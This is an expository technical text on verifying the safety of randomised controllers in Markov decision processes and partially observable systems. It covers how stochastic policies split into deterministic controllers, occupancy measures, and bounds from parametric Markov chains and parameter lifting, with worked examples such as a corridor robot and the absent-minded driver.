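Small risks accumulate over many segments. If each segment has a failure probability of up to 0.1%, the bound on the total failure probability over 1,000 segments is 63%. Keeping that total below 1% requires a bound of about 0.001% per segment. A run can continue indefinitely without accumulating risk only if every segment has zero risk.

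The policy can also draw a new controller at each handover. The bound still holds if every controller it can draw meets the same conditions for that segment and the drawn controller runs until the segment ends. This is easier to achieve than a common invariant, because the controllers need to share only the states where segments begin and end. In the repeated two-step example, both controllers satisfy the conditions with S = {0} and no risk, so drawing only in state 0 is safe.

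Segments can also end when the system reaches a target instead of after a fixed number of steps. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*. They trained a neural policy for each part of a task, together with a function that is at most 1 at the start, is at least λ in unsafe states, and falls on average by at least a fixed amount each step until the system reaches the target. Dividing this function by λ gives the earlier conditions on V, so the risk of entering an unsafe state is at most 1/λ. The steady fall also guarantees that the system reaches either the target or an unsafe state, so it reaches the target safely with probability at least 1−1/λ.

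Žikelić and colleagues tightened this bound by using the fact that a system that can move only a limited distance per step needs many steps to reach an unsafe state. In one example with λ = 100, the tighter bound raises the guaranteed probability of success from 99% to 99.87%.

Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on an agent that crosses a grid of nine rooms while random disturbances push it off course. With a single policy for the whole journey, the agent sometimes hit a wall, and the verifier could not prove any guarantee. The algorithm then split the journey into three parts, with each part's target region serving as the next part's starting region. It certified success probabilities of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which multiply to about 33% for the whole journey. The simulated paths they show for these three policies never touch a wall, so the true success rate may be much higher than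 the certified one.

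## Can every stochastic policy be split into deterministic controllers?

In a Markov decision process, every stochastic policy behaves exactly as if it picked a deterministic controller at random at the start of each run. However, it may need infinitely many controllers to pick from, and most of them may need unlimited memory. Finitely many are enough if the policy has finite memory and redraws the controller at every step, or if only a few of the policy's averages have to match. Either way, the resulting controllers may be ones that nobody has certified.

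### Kuhn's theorem

Random draws at the start of a run and random draws at each step can produce the same distributions over runs, provided that the odds at each step may depend on the whole history and the player has perfect recall. A player with perfect recall never forgets an earlier observation or an earlier action of their own, but doesn't need to see the full state. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), an overview of controller design, recounts that the mathematician Harold Kuhn proved this equivalence for games on finite trees and Robert Aumann extended it to infinite games.

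To turn a start-of-run draw into per-step odds, keep track of which controllers fit the history so far, meaning that they would have taken the same actions. If the draw picks controller i with probability wᵢ, the equivalent per-step policy takes action a after history h with probability

$$\sigma(a \mid h) = \frac{\text{total } w_i \text{ of the controllers that fit } h \text{ and take } a \text{ next}}{\text{total } w_i \text{ of the controllers that fit } h}.$$

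The system's own transition probabilities are the same for every controller that fits the history, so they cancel.

Suppose the corridor robot draws always-slow with probability 0.5, the two-memory controller (slow once, then fast) with probability 0.3 and always-fast with probability 0.2, and that all three leave the dock slowly. On its first attempt in the corridor, the robot goes fast with probability 0.2. If it goes slow and stays in the corridor, it can't have drawn always-fast, so it goes fast next time with probability 0.3 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.375. After two slow attempts, it must have drawn always-slow, so it never goes fast.

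Drawing a controller at every step with the original weights gives a different policy from drawing one at the start of the run. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) shows that the two policies have the same expected payoff in a repeated game with a single state if all the strategies are memoryless. With several states, or against opponents with memory, the payoffs can differ.

The conversion can also fail without perfect recall. In the two-step example, the system fails if its two actions differ. Suppose the controller can count steps but cannot see the state or remember its first action. A start-of-run draw between always-a and always-b still never fails. A per-step policy that takes a with probability p₁ at the first step and p₂ at the second fails with probability p₁(1−p₂) + (1−p₁)p₂. This is zero only if p₁ and p₂ are both 0 or both 1, so a per-step policy that never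 fails must be deterministic. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) concludes that, in general, per-step policies are strictly weaker than start-of-run draws without perfect recall.

A policy that chooses each action at random during a run can instead make all its random choices before the run begins. For every history that might arise, it draws in advance the action it will take there. These choices define a deterministic controller, whose probability over a finite number of steps is the product of the probabilities of the choices.

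For the two-step example with a fair coin at each step, this gives four behaviours, each with probability 1/4: always-a, always-b, a then b, and b then a. The last two always fail, which accounts for the policy's 50% failure rate. An engineer who certified always-a and always-b has certified only half of the controllers that make up the policy.

### Why a coin flip has no finite split

The number of controllers grows quickly with the length of the run. In a system with one state and two actions, suppose a policy chooses between the actions with a fair coin at every step. Over 20 steps, this policy corresponds to a uniform random choice among 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 deterministic action sequences, and each further step doubles that number.

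If the run never ends, no finite mixture of deterministic controllers can match the coin. Main and Randour prove this by comparing the probabilities of single infinite runs. The coin produces any given sequence of k actions with probability 1/2ᵏ, so any given infinite sequence has probability zero. A deterministic controller produces exactly one infinite sequence, because the system itself has no randomness. In a mixture of n controllers, at least one has weight 1/n or more, so its sequence has probability at least 1/n under the mixture but zero under the coin.

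Giving the components more memory doesn't help, because the proof doesn't assume a memory limit. Even an infinite list of controllers fails, because some controller on it must have positive weight. An equivalent random draw at the start of the run must spread its probability over uncountably many controllers, each with probability zero.

Nearly all of these controllers need infinite memory. In the one-state system, a deterministic controller with k memory states must return to an earlier memory state within k steps, and from then on its actions repeat. Finite controllers therefore produce only sequences that end in a repeating pattern. There are only countably many such sequences, and each has probability zero under the coin, so with probability 1 the coin produces a sequence that no finite deterministic controller can produce.

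### A million memory states to replace twenty

Kuhn's theorem fails in only one direction when memory is finite. Main and Randour prove that the other direction holds, so a machine that randomizes its actions can always reproduce a random choice, made at the start of the run, among finitely many finite controllers. The machine tracks which controllers are still consistent with the history and what memory state each would be in, then applies the conversion formula.

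This bookkeeping can require exponentially more memory. In their example, rephrased here as a building, a hub leads at random to one of n numbered rooms or to a final room. In room i, the controller can take action i or action b, and both return it to the hub. In the final room, it can take any numbered action, and it stays there. Controller i takes action i in room i and in the final room, and b in the other rooms. The policy starts by picking one of the n controllers with equal probability.

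If the policy takes b in rooms 1 and 4, it cannot be running controller 1 or 4. A per-step policy that reaches the final room must therefore choose evenly among the remaining numbers. Any non-empty set of numbers may remain, and each set requires different odds, so the machine needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 memory states. For n = 20, the building has 22 locations, and the start-of-run draw needs 20 memory states, while the equivalent machine with random actions needs at least 1,048,575. It is therefore better for a verifier to keep such a policy as a start-of-run draw and check the 20 controllers separately, since a guarantee of avoidance that holds for every controller also holds for the policy.

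### Where finite machines can randomise

A finite machine can randomise its starting memory state, its actions and its memory updates, and Main and Randour compare all eight combinations of these. They treat two policies as equivalent if they give the same distribution over runs from every initial state, whatever any other players do.

| Random start | Random action | Random update | What the machine can produce |
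|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | A single deterministic controller |
| Yes | No | No | Start-of-run draws among finitely many finite controllers |
| No | Yes | No | All of those draws, and repeated coin flips |
| Yes | Yes | No | Everything in the row above, and more |
| No | No | Yes | Some policies that no row above can produce, but never a random first action |
| No | Yes | Yes | Every stochastic policy with finite memory |
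| Yes | No | Yes | Every stochastic policy with finite memory |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Every stochastic policy with finite memory |

All the differences between classes already appear in the system with one state and two actions. The classification also holds with several players and partial observation, as long as players can see their own actions.

A hidden draw explains why adding a random start to random actions makes a machine more powerful. Suppose a machine starts in memory state 1 or 2 with equal probability and never changes state. In state 1 it flips a fair coin between a and b at every step, and in state 2 it always plays b. After k plays of b in a row, the probability that the machine is in state 1 has fallen to 1/(2ᵏ + 1). The probability that it plays a next is half of that:

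$$\frac{1}{2(2^k+1)} = \tfrac14,\ \tfrac16,\ \tfrac1{10},\ \tfrac1{18},\ \dots \quad \text{for } k = 0, 1, 2, 3, \dots$$

This probability is never zero, so the policy could still play a at any step. But with probability 1/2 it never plays a, because it starts in state 2 half of the time.

If a finite machine's only randomness is in its actions, it cannot always have a chance of playing a and also have a chance of never playing it. The history determines the machine's memory state exactly, and there are finitely many memory states. So if the machine always might play a, its probability of doing so never drops below some fixed p > 0. The probability of avoiding a for T steps is then at most (1−p)ᵀ, which goes to zero as T grows, so the machine eventually plays a with probability 1.

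The difference matters if a leads to a hazard. The policy with the hidden draw then fails in half of its runs, while any machine of the weaker type that always might play a is certain to fail eventually. If a machine of the weaker type doesn't have to keep a possible, it can copy the policy's exact odds for 20 steps and then play b forever, which brings its failure rate within one in two million of 50%.

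Random updates let a machine repeat the hidden draw during the run. Main and Randour describe a policy that plays b first and again after every a, and then makes a new hidden draw like the one above. A machine without random updates can't reproduce this policy. Each memory state it might be in leads to just one next state, so the number of possible memory states never grows. That number must also fall after each hidden draw that ends in a, because playing a rules out any memory state in which the machine could not have played it. Since the policy may play a any number of times, a machine with finitely many memory states would eventually run out of them.

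### Cutting the odds into slices

Every stochastic policy with finite memory can be reproduced by a machine with a random start and random updates but deterministic actions (seventh row of the table). In effect, the machine draws a deterministic rule before each step and uses it only for that step. Main and Randour's construction needs surprisingly few rules.

Their example is a memoryless policy with three states and three actions. In state 1 it takes a₁ or a₂ with probability 1/2 each. In state 2 it takes each of the three actions with probability 1/3. In state 3 it takes a₁ with probability 1/3, a₂ with probability 1/6 and a₃ with probability 1/2.

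We can represent each state by a bar of length 1, divided into segments for a₁, a₂ and a₃, in that order, with lengths equal to their probabilities. The bar for state 1 has a boundary at 1/2, the bar for state 2 has boundaries at 1/3 and 2/3, and the bar for state 3 has boundaries at 1/3 and 1/2. Stacking the bars and cutting through all three at 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 gives four slices, each containing one action per state.

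| Slice | Width | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 1/3 | a₁ | a₁ | a₁ |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/6 | a₁ | a₂ | a₂ |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/6 | a₂ | a₂ | a₃ |
| 2/3 to 1 | 1/3 | a₂ | a₃ | a₃ |

Each row is a deterministic memoryless rule, and at every step the machine draws a row with probability equal to the row's width. In state 3, for example, it takes a₃ if it draws either of the last two rows, which has probability 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2, as required. There are 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 deterministic rules that use only actions this policy might take, but four are enough. The number of slices depends on the order of the actions, and putting a₂ before a₁ in every bar would give five.

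If the policy has memory, the construction makes a separate set of slices for each memory state. At each update, the machine draws the next memory state with the original odds and then one of that state's slices. With |M| memory states, |S| system states and |A| actions, the new machine needs at most

$$|M|\,\big(|S|(|A|-1)+1\big)$$

memory states. The bound is 7 for the example. For a memoryless policy with 1,000 states and four actions it is 3,001, although the number of deterministic rules is 4¹⁰⁰⁰. Unlike the conversion of start-of-run draws, this construction works even if the controller can't see its own actions.

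We can learn very little about a policy's safety from its deterministic controllers alone. In the two-step example, suppose the policy flips a fair coin in states 0, 1 and 2. Every bar then has its only boundary at 1/2, so the construction gives two slices, always-a and always-b. Neither controller ever fails from state 0, but the policy fails half the time.

The construction also works if each state has its own order of actions, because each draw decides only one action in one state. If b comes before a in states 1 and 2, the two slices become "a in state 0, b elsewhere" and "b in state 0, a elsewhere", and both rules always fail. The same policy, with its 50% failure rate, can therefore be split either into two rules that never fail or into two that always fail.

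A certificate for the policy has to hold even if the rule is redrawn at every step, as a common invariant does. The engineer can look for a common invariant using either split. Both splits have the same ones, because in every state the rules of each split together take exactly the actions that the policy might take.

### Matching averages instead of runs

Often an engineer needs to preserve only a few of the policy's averages, such as the mean delivery time and the expected number of falls. This takes far fewer controllers, and the engineer needs to pick one at random only once, at the start of the run.

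The main tool is the occupancy measure, which records how much use a policy makes of each action in each state. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, define it for finite systems with a discount factor γ below 1:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

If action a in state s earns a reward r(s,a), the expected total reward is the sum of r(s,a)Q(s,a) over all states and actions. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected total reward for every reward of this form.

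With μ(s') as the probability of starting in s', the possible occupancy measures are exactly the non-negative solutions of

$$\sum_a Q(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, Q(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s'.$$

The left side counts visits to s', and the right side counts the ways to get there, either by starting there or by arriving from the previous state. These conditions are linear, so the solutions form a convex polytope.

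The corners of the polytope are the occupancy measures of deterministic memoryless policies. To see that each of these is a corner, suppose the occupancy measure of such a policy is the average of two occupancy measures. Neither can give weight to a state-action pair that has zero weight in the average, so both come from policies that take the same action as the original policy in every state they visit. Both measures therefore equal the original, so it is a corner. If a policy randomises in a state it visits, its occupancy measure isn't a corner, because it is a weighted average of the occupancy measures of policies that each always take a single action in that state.

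Denardo and colleagues give a formula for the weights. Let π be a memoryless policy that randomises in state y, and let πₐ be the same policy except that it always takes a in y. The weight of πₐ is

$$\frac{Q_\pi(y,a)}{\text{expected discounted visits to } y \text{ under } \pi_a}.$$

The formula also works without discounting for the corridor robot, because the robot reaches the ward with probability 1 under every policy. Suppose the robot goes fast on 30% of its attempts and always chooses slow in the dock and stairwell. It makes 1/0.83 ≈ 1.205 attempts per run on average, of which 0.361 are fast. Always-fast makes 1.111 attempts per run on average, so its weight is 0.361/1.111 ≈ 32.5%. The weight exceeds 30% because always-fast makes fewer attempts per run than always-slow, so it takes more than 30% of the runs to produce 30% of the attempts.

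Luo and Pappas give the reverse conversion for long-run averages, under their assumption that every memoryless policy settles into a single group of states. If two deterministic policies differ only in state y, visit it in fractions ν₁ and ν₂ of all steps, and have weights b and 1−b in a start-of-run draw, the per-step probability of following the first in y is

$$\frac{b\,\nu_1}{b\,\nu_1 + (1-b)\,\nu_2}.$$

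The start-of-run draw between always-fast and always-slow now matches the robot's average numbers of slow attempts, fast attempts and falls, but not its chance of ever falling. That chance is 0.325 × 0.1 ≈ 3.25% for the draw and 3.49% for the original policy, which spreads the same average number of falls over more runs. If the limit is 3.3%, a proof that the draw meets it is correct but does not apply to the original policy, which exceeds it.

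A third controller, which goes fast until the first fall and slow afterwards, can correct the chance of falling. The table compares the original policy with the two draws. The last column shows the draw that picks always-slow in about 65% of runs, the third controller in 24% and always-fast in 11%.

| | Original per-step policy | Draw from two controllers | Draw from three controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
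| Slow attempts per run | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| Fast attempts per run | 0.361 | 0.361 | 0.361 |
| Falls per run | 0.0361 | 0.0361 | 0.0361 |
| Chance of ever falling | 3.49% | 3.25% | 3.49% |
| Runs that use both speeds in the corridor | 7.0% | 0% | 2.4% |

The last row shows that the three-controller draw still isn't the same policy. Its third controller is also new. Certificates for always-slow and always-fast would not cover it, because it goes slow after a fall, which neither of them ever does.

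A split need not be unique either. In an example from Denardo and colleagues, a system starts in one of two states with equal probability and stays there forever, while the policy chooses between two actions by a fair coin toss at every step. Choosing at the start, with equal probability, between a controller that always takes the first action and one that always takes the second gives the same occupancy measure as this policy. So does choosing in the same way between the two controllers that take different actions in the two states. In any run, each of these four controllers repeats one action, whereas the original policy almost always uses both.

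### How many controllers do several averages need?

The three controllers in the robot example illustrate the general rule that d + 1 deterministic controllers are enough to match d averages. Each policy can be represented as a point in d-dimensional space, with its d averages as coordinates. Drawing one controller at random at the start of each run puts the mix at a weighted average of the controllers' points. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in d dimensions is also a weighted average of at most d + 1 of those points. In the plane, for example, it always lies in a triangle formed by three of the points, on a segment between two of them, or at one of them.

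How much memory the controllers need depends on which averages they must match. Main and Randour (2025) allow almost any payoff whose expected value is finite under every strategy. This includes the probability of any event, such as ever falling, because that probability is the expected value of a payoff that is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. They prove that randomly choosing one of at most d + 1 deterministic strategies at the start of a run can exactly match the d expected payoffs of any strategy. The deterministic strategies may need memory, as the robot's third controller does to remember whether the robot has fallen.

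The commuter who chooses between a bicycle and an unreliable train has two payoffs, the chance of arriving on time and the journey time, so d is 2. The rule allows three strategies, but the commuter needs to draw from only two.

If expected payoffs can be infinite, Main and Randour guarantee only an approximation, to any desired precision. Suppose strategy r has an expected payoff of 2ʳ, for r = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a random draw picks it with probability 1/2ʳ⁺¹. Each strategy's expected payoff is finite, but each adds 1/2 to the expected payoff of the draw, which is therefore infinite. A draw among finitely many of these strategies can have an arbitrarily large expected payoff, but not an infinite one.

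Memory requirements can also grow without limit even when all payoffs are finite. In another of their examples, a controller collects one type of reward until it makes an irreversible switch to another type. The first type loses half of its value with each step of delay, and the second loses a quarter. Switching after one, two or three rounds earns 1, 1.5 or 1.75 of the first type and 4, 3.25 or about 2.69 of the second. Each waiting time gives a different corner of the set of possible payoffs, so the set has infinitely many corners and isn't a polytope. No randomised strategy can reach a corner. Choosing randomly between switching after one round and switching after three can also earn 3.25 of the second type on average, but then it earns only about 1.43 of the first, compared with 1.5 for switching after two. A controller that has to switch after exactly r rounds needs enough memory to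 count to r.

Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, give conditions under which memoryless controllers are enough. The system must eventually enter a set of states that it never leaves and where it earns no more reward, as the robot does in the ward. The expected time to get there must be finite under every policy, and the contribution of ever longer runs to that time must shrink to zero uniformly across policies. Then, for d bounded rewards that depend on the state and action, a mixture of d + 1 deterministic memoryless policies matches the expected totals of any policy, even if the state space is infinite.

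"Ever falling" is not such a reward in the original robot model, because the stairwell is the same state on the first fall as on the second. It becomes one if we add a flag to the state that records whether the robot has fallen, and the third controller then needs no memory of its own.

At most d + 1 deterministic policies are needed. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau calculate the exact minimum from the geometry of the occupancy measures. Among the measures that give the required averages, they look for one on a face of the lowest possible dimension. If that face is a corner, one deterministic policy is enough; if it is an edge, two are needed, and so on.

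Constrained optimisation follows the same pattern. For finite discounted systems, Denardo and colleagues prove that if any policy satisfies K caps or minimums on expected totals, then some optimal policy is a random draw among at most K + 1 deterministic memoryless policies. These policies can be ordered so that each differs from the next in exactly one state. Luo and Pappas need only K policies for K long-run average costs when the aim is to minimise a score that rises with each cost, because an optimal policy's costs then lie on the boundary of the set of possible costs, which has one dimension fewer than the set.

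These theorems guarantee that suitable controllers exist, but not that an engineer's certified controllers are among them. They also don't preserve properties outside the chosen averages. For example, suppose one robot always takes a 10-step route that avoids the stairwell. Another chooses with equal odds between a 15-step detour and a 5-step route on which it may fall down the stairs without losing time. Both take 10 steps on average, but only the second robot's reachable set contains the stairwell.

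An engineer can prevent this by including the probability of entering a hazard among the averages to match. If that probability is zero for the original policy, it must also be zero for every controller that can be drawn at the start of a run, since the mix is sure to avoid the hazard only if all its controllers are. Matching this extra average adds at most one controller to the mix.

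## Why can checking every deterministic controller still miss the worst case?

When a policy sees the full state, no random policy is more dangerous than the worst deterministic one, so checking every deterministic controller finds the worst case. This stops being true when several states look the same to the policy, because it must then use the same action probabilities in all of them. The check can also miss the worst case when several agents randomize independently or when part of the environment is unknown.

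### States that look alike

In the two-step example, a policy fails if its two actions differ. Suppose the policy has no memory and cannot tell states 0, 1 and 2 apart. The only deterministic controllers are then always-a and always-b, which never fail. Checking both therefore misses the failures of a stochastic policy that picks a with probability p independently at each step. That policy fails with probability 2p(1−p), which peaks at 50% when p = 1/2.

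The worst controller in the fully observed version takes a in state 0 and b in state 1. That controller is no longer available, but one that chooses actions by flipping a coin can still take the same two actions by chance.

If the system returns to state 0 after every success, each deterministic controller stays safe forever, but any randomisation, however slight, eventually leads to the hazard with probability 1. *Strengthening Deterministic Policies for POMDPs* (Winterer, Wimmer et al.) gives a four-state example in which the goal is to reach a certain state. Deterministic memoryless policies reach it with probability at most 50%, while any policy that gives both actions some probability reaches it with probability 1. If that state were a hazard instead of a goal, checking only the deterministic memoryless policies would miss the worst case.

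### The absent-minded driver

Game theorists know the effect from a problem that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein posed. A driver will pass two identical exits and cannot remember, on reaching one, whether it is the first or the second. Leaving at the first exit pays 0, leaving at the second pays 4, and driving past both pays 1. The driver has two deterministic plans. Always leaving pays 0 and always continuing pays 1. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the expected payoff is

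$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2,$$

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Now suppose the second exit leads to a hazard. Neither deterministic plan ever takes it, but the random plan takes it with probability p(1−p), which can be as high as 25%.

Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan made the corresponding point about reinforcement learning in 1994. Their agent moves between two states that look alike. In one state, action a earns a reward and takes the agent to the other state, while action b brings an equal penalty and leaves it there. In the other state, the actions swap roles. A deterministic memoryless agent earns the reward at most once and is then penalized at every step. An agent that chooses by flipping a fair coin averages zero reward. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between a and b and, after at most one mistake, earn the reward every time.

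In the same system, both deterministic controllers can pass a check that the stochastic policy fails. Suppose the requirement limits how often the agent changes state. Both deterministic controllers change state at most once in an entire run, so they meet any positive limit on the long-run average. The coin-flipping policy changes state in half of all steps, so it violates any limit below one half.

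### A ratio of polynomials

To find the most dangerous odds, a verifier can leave them as unknowns. A parametric Markov chain is a Markov chain whose transition probabilities are polynomials in one or more parameters, such as p, and each choice of values for the parameters gives an ordinary chain. Let h(s) be the probability of ever entering a hazard from state s. It equals 1 on hazards, 0 in states that cannot reach one, and elsewhere

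$$h(s) = \sum_{s'} P_p(s' \mid s)\, h(s').$$

These equations are linear in the unknown values h(s), and solving them takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The solution is therefore a ratio of two polynomials in the parameters, as Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, explain. (The ratio may fail at values that remove a transition from the chain.)

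For the corridor robot that goes fast with probability x, the hazard probability h is x/(8 + 2x). It rises from 0 at x = 0 to 10% at x = 1, so the worst policy is deterministic. This happens because the choice of speed matters in only one state. A parameter that occurs in one state appears in only one of the equations, which makes h a ratio of two linear functions of that parameter. Such a ratio either rises or falls over the whole range. If every state has its own parameters, the verifier can therefore push them to 0 or 1, one state at a time, without lowering h, until it reaches a deterministic controller.

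When states look alike, one parameter appears in several equations and the argument breaks down. Suppose that after each success in the two-step example, the system returns to state 0 with probability 0.9 and otherwise stops. Then

$$P(\text{hazard}) = \frac{2p(1-p)}{0.1 + 1.8\,p(1-p)}.$$

The hazard probability is 0 at both ends, 91% in the middle, and already 17% at p = 0.01. If the system always returns, the probability jumps from 0 at the two ends to 1 everywhere between them, so the results of checking the deterministic controllers don't hold even for the policies closest to them.

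### How hard is it to find the worst odds?

The method extends to controllers with memory. *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) proves that, for a given partially observed system, one parametric chain represents all the controllers with k memory states. This is the earlier chain over pairs of system and memory states, with the controller's probabilities left as parameters. System states with the same observation share their parameters, and choosing parameter values means choosing a controller.

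Proving that a whole region of parameter values meets a requirement therefore certifies infinitely many controllers. An engineer could use such a proof to show that a controller will still meet the requirement after a small change in its odds.

Exact proofs of this kind are hard to compute. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) classifies the task as co-∃ℝ-complete, which makes it as hard as deciding that a polynomial equation in many unknowns has no real solution. The opposite task, finding a setting that pushes the probability past a threshold, is ∃ℝ-complete even if the chain has no loops, according to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024). The difficulty comes from the number of parameters. When that number is fixed, polynomial time is enough, according to Junges and colleagues (2020).

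Restricting the search to deterministic controllers makes the problem somewhat easier, though still hard. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) lists finding the best deterministic memoryless policy as NP-complete. Finding the best random one is NP-hard and in PSPACE, but was not known to be in NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (2011) proves that the problem is also NP-hard for "blind" controllers, which, like the driver, observe nothing. It adds that placing the problem in NP would settle long-standing questions about comparing sums of square roots.

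*Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) proves that every partially observed problem has an optimal memoryless policy that randomises only to a limited extent. If a verifier treats entering a hazard as the reward, the worst memoryless policy is the optimal one, so the verifier may be able to search only those with limited randomisation.

For avoidance, by contrast, checking every deterministic controller takes more work than checking every random one, and it proves less. A verifier can find out whether any random memoryless controller can reach the hazard by setting every parameter to 1/2 and searching the resulting graph, which takes polynomial time. Junges and colleagues prove that the same question about deterministic controllers is NP-complete. Their proof encodes a logic puzzle in which each parameter stands for a true-or-false variable. A deterministic controller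 has to give a variable the same value wherever it occurs, so it reaches the hazard only if its values satisfy every clause. A random controller can act as if the variable were true on one visit and false on the next, so it has some chance of reaching the hazard even when the clauses contradict each other and no deterministic controller can reach it.

### A looser bound that is easier to compute

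Parameter lifting gives up some precision for speed. It keeps each parameter's range but lets the value differ from state to state, even where the real policy must use the same value in all of them. Standard model-checking methods can then find the relaxed system's highest hazard probability in polynomial time. The relaxed system allows everything the real policy can do and more, so this maximum is a sound upper bound on the real policy's hazard probability.

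In an example from Heck and colleagues, the system reaches the target with probability p(1−p)q, where p lies between 0.3 and 0.6 and q between 0.6 and 0.7. Testing only the extreme values of the parameters underestimates the maximum probability, and lifting overestimates it.

| Method | Highest probability |
|---|---|
| Testing the extreme values of p and q | 16.8% |
| True maximum, at p = 0.5 and q = 0.7 | 17.5% |
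| Parameter lifting | 29.4% |

Lifting gives a bound of 29.4% because it uses p = 0.6 in the first state and p = 0.3 in the second. If the limit is 20%, the system meets it, but this bound is too loose to prove it. The verifier then splits the range of p. For values from 0.3 to 0.4, the bound is 19.6%, which passes. For values from 0.4 to 0.6, it is 25.2%, so the verifier has to split that range further. The proof takes at least six checks.

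In the two-step example with look-alike states, lifting over the whole range of p gives a bound of 100%, the same as for a policy that can observe the full state. The bounds match because allowing a different value of p in each state is equivalent to letting the policy tell the states apart. If the verifier splits the range into an even number of equal pieces, the bound exceeds the true maximum by half the width of a piece.

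| Pieces | Upper bound on the hazard probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 4 | 62.5% |
| 8 | 56.25% |
| 50 | 51% |

Checking fifty pieces of one parameter's range is easy, but with ten parameters, cutting each range into fifty would produce about 10¹⁷ combinations. A good verifier, however, splits only where the bound is too high.

Heck and colleagues reduce the splitting by rewriting the chain first. In their p(1−p)q example, they merge the two steps that depend on p into one with probability p(1−p), which lies between 0.21 and 0.25. A single check then proves the 20% limit. Within seconds, their software solved some problems with up to 100 parameters that the standard method could not solve.

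Another rewriting moves the random draw earlier. Suppose a commuter picks the bike or the bus at random before knowing the wind. The bike is on time only if the wind is right, and the bus is late 60% of the time. Lifting lets the commuter choose separately for each wind direction, and so cycle only when the wind is wrong, which gives a lower bound of 20% on the chance of arriving on time. In the rewritten model, the commuter draws before the wind is determined, and the bound is 40%, which is exact.

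Standard lifting also requires every transition to have a nonzero probability throughout the region. This excludes settings where a parameter is 0 or 1, including the deterministic controllers. The generalised method includes these settings, which matters when the hazard probability jumps at the ends of the range, as in the endlessly repeated two-step example.

### What memory restores

Checking every deterministic policy is enough to find the worst case if the policies have unlimited memory. *Randomness for Free* (Chatterjee, Doyen et al., 2010) proves that for any random policy in a partially observed system, and any event, some deterministic policy with access to the same observations and past actions makes the event at least as likely. The random policy is an average over deterministic ones, as in Kuhn's theorem, and at least one of these must be at or above the average. If the event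 is "the system enters a hazard", the worst deterministic policy is therefore at least as bad as the worst random one.

In the two-step example, two memory states are enough, because a controller that can count to two can take a and then b.

| Controllers that cannot tell states 0, 1 and 2 apart | Highest hazard probability |
|---|---|
| Deterministic, memoryless | 0% |
| Random, memoryless | 50% |
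| Deterministic, with two memory states | 100% |

The last row gives a valid bound for the memoryless random policy, but the bound is twice as high as it needs to be. By adding memory to the controllers under test, the engineer has gone from underestimating the worst case to overestimating it.

The memory a deterministic controller needs depends on the guarantee. For avoidance, *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) shows that it may need memory proportional to the number of system states, and that this much is always enough. In the paper's example, only one sequence of actions leads to the target, any wrong action ends the attempt for good, and all the states before the target look alike, so a deterministic controller has to remember how far it has got. A memoryless controller that chooses actions by flipping a fair coin can find the sequence by chance,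 although for 20 steps with two actions it does so only about once in a million runs. For probability caps, no fixed amount of memory is enough in general, and Junges and colleagues note that determining what controllers with unlimited memory can achieve is undecidable.

Adding memory only where it makes a difference takes less computation. Winterer and colleagues split an observation into two if the previous observation and action are enough to distinguish the states that produce it. In the two-step example, the system enters state 1 only after a and state 2 only after b, so the two states can have different labels. Deterministic memoryless controllers can then take a in state 0 and b in state 1, and the check finds the failure. The split adds no states or transitions to the model.

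The extra memory also gives engineers better controllers to choose from. Carr, Jansen and Topcu's *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* describes a system that starts in one of three states the controller can't tell apart and must reach a target with at least 90% probability. A controller that always goes up reaches the target in a third of runs. A controller with two memory states meets the requirement by alternating between up and down.

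### Two agents and two coins

Two robots meet in a narrow corridor. Each can keep to its own left or its own right, and they pass safely if both make the same choice. An engineer certifies two pairs of controllers, one in which both robots keep left and one in which both keep right. If each robot flips its own coin and keeps left with probability q, they collide with probability 2q(1−q), which is 1/2 for fair coins. If both follow the same coin flip, they never collide.

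The formula is the same as in the two-step example. Neither robot can see the other's draw, just as the policy in that example could not remember its first draw when it made the second.

Suppose all the robots in a fleet run the same deterministic program, either "left" or "right", and checks show that both are safe. If each robot instead picks its program at random, some may run "left" while others run "right", a combination that neither check covered. When five robots each flip a fair coin, all five pick the same program only 6.25% of the time. The engineer could have found the danger by also checking pairs of robots that run different programs, because a robot running "left" always collides with one running "right".

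In decentralised control, several agents pursue one goal while each acts on its own observations. Researchers in that field call a shared coin a correlation device. Daniel Bernstein, Eric Hansen and Shlomo Zilberstein added one to finite-state controllers in 2005, when they extended Poupart and Boutilier's algorithm to several agents. The device is a small random process that every agent can observe and none can influence, so the agents can coordinate their draws without sending each other messages. Suppose it shows signal c with probability d(c). Two agents with observations o₁ and o₂ then take actions a₁ and a₂ with probability

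$$\sum_c d(c)\, \pi_1(a_1 \mid o_1, c)\, \pi_2(a_2 \mid o_2, c).$$

Without the device, the probability of each pair of actions is the product of the two agents' own probabilities, so if both-left and both-right can each occur, the mismatched pairs can too. The device can reduce the probability of the mismatched pairs to zero without ruling out either matched pair.

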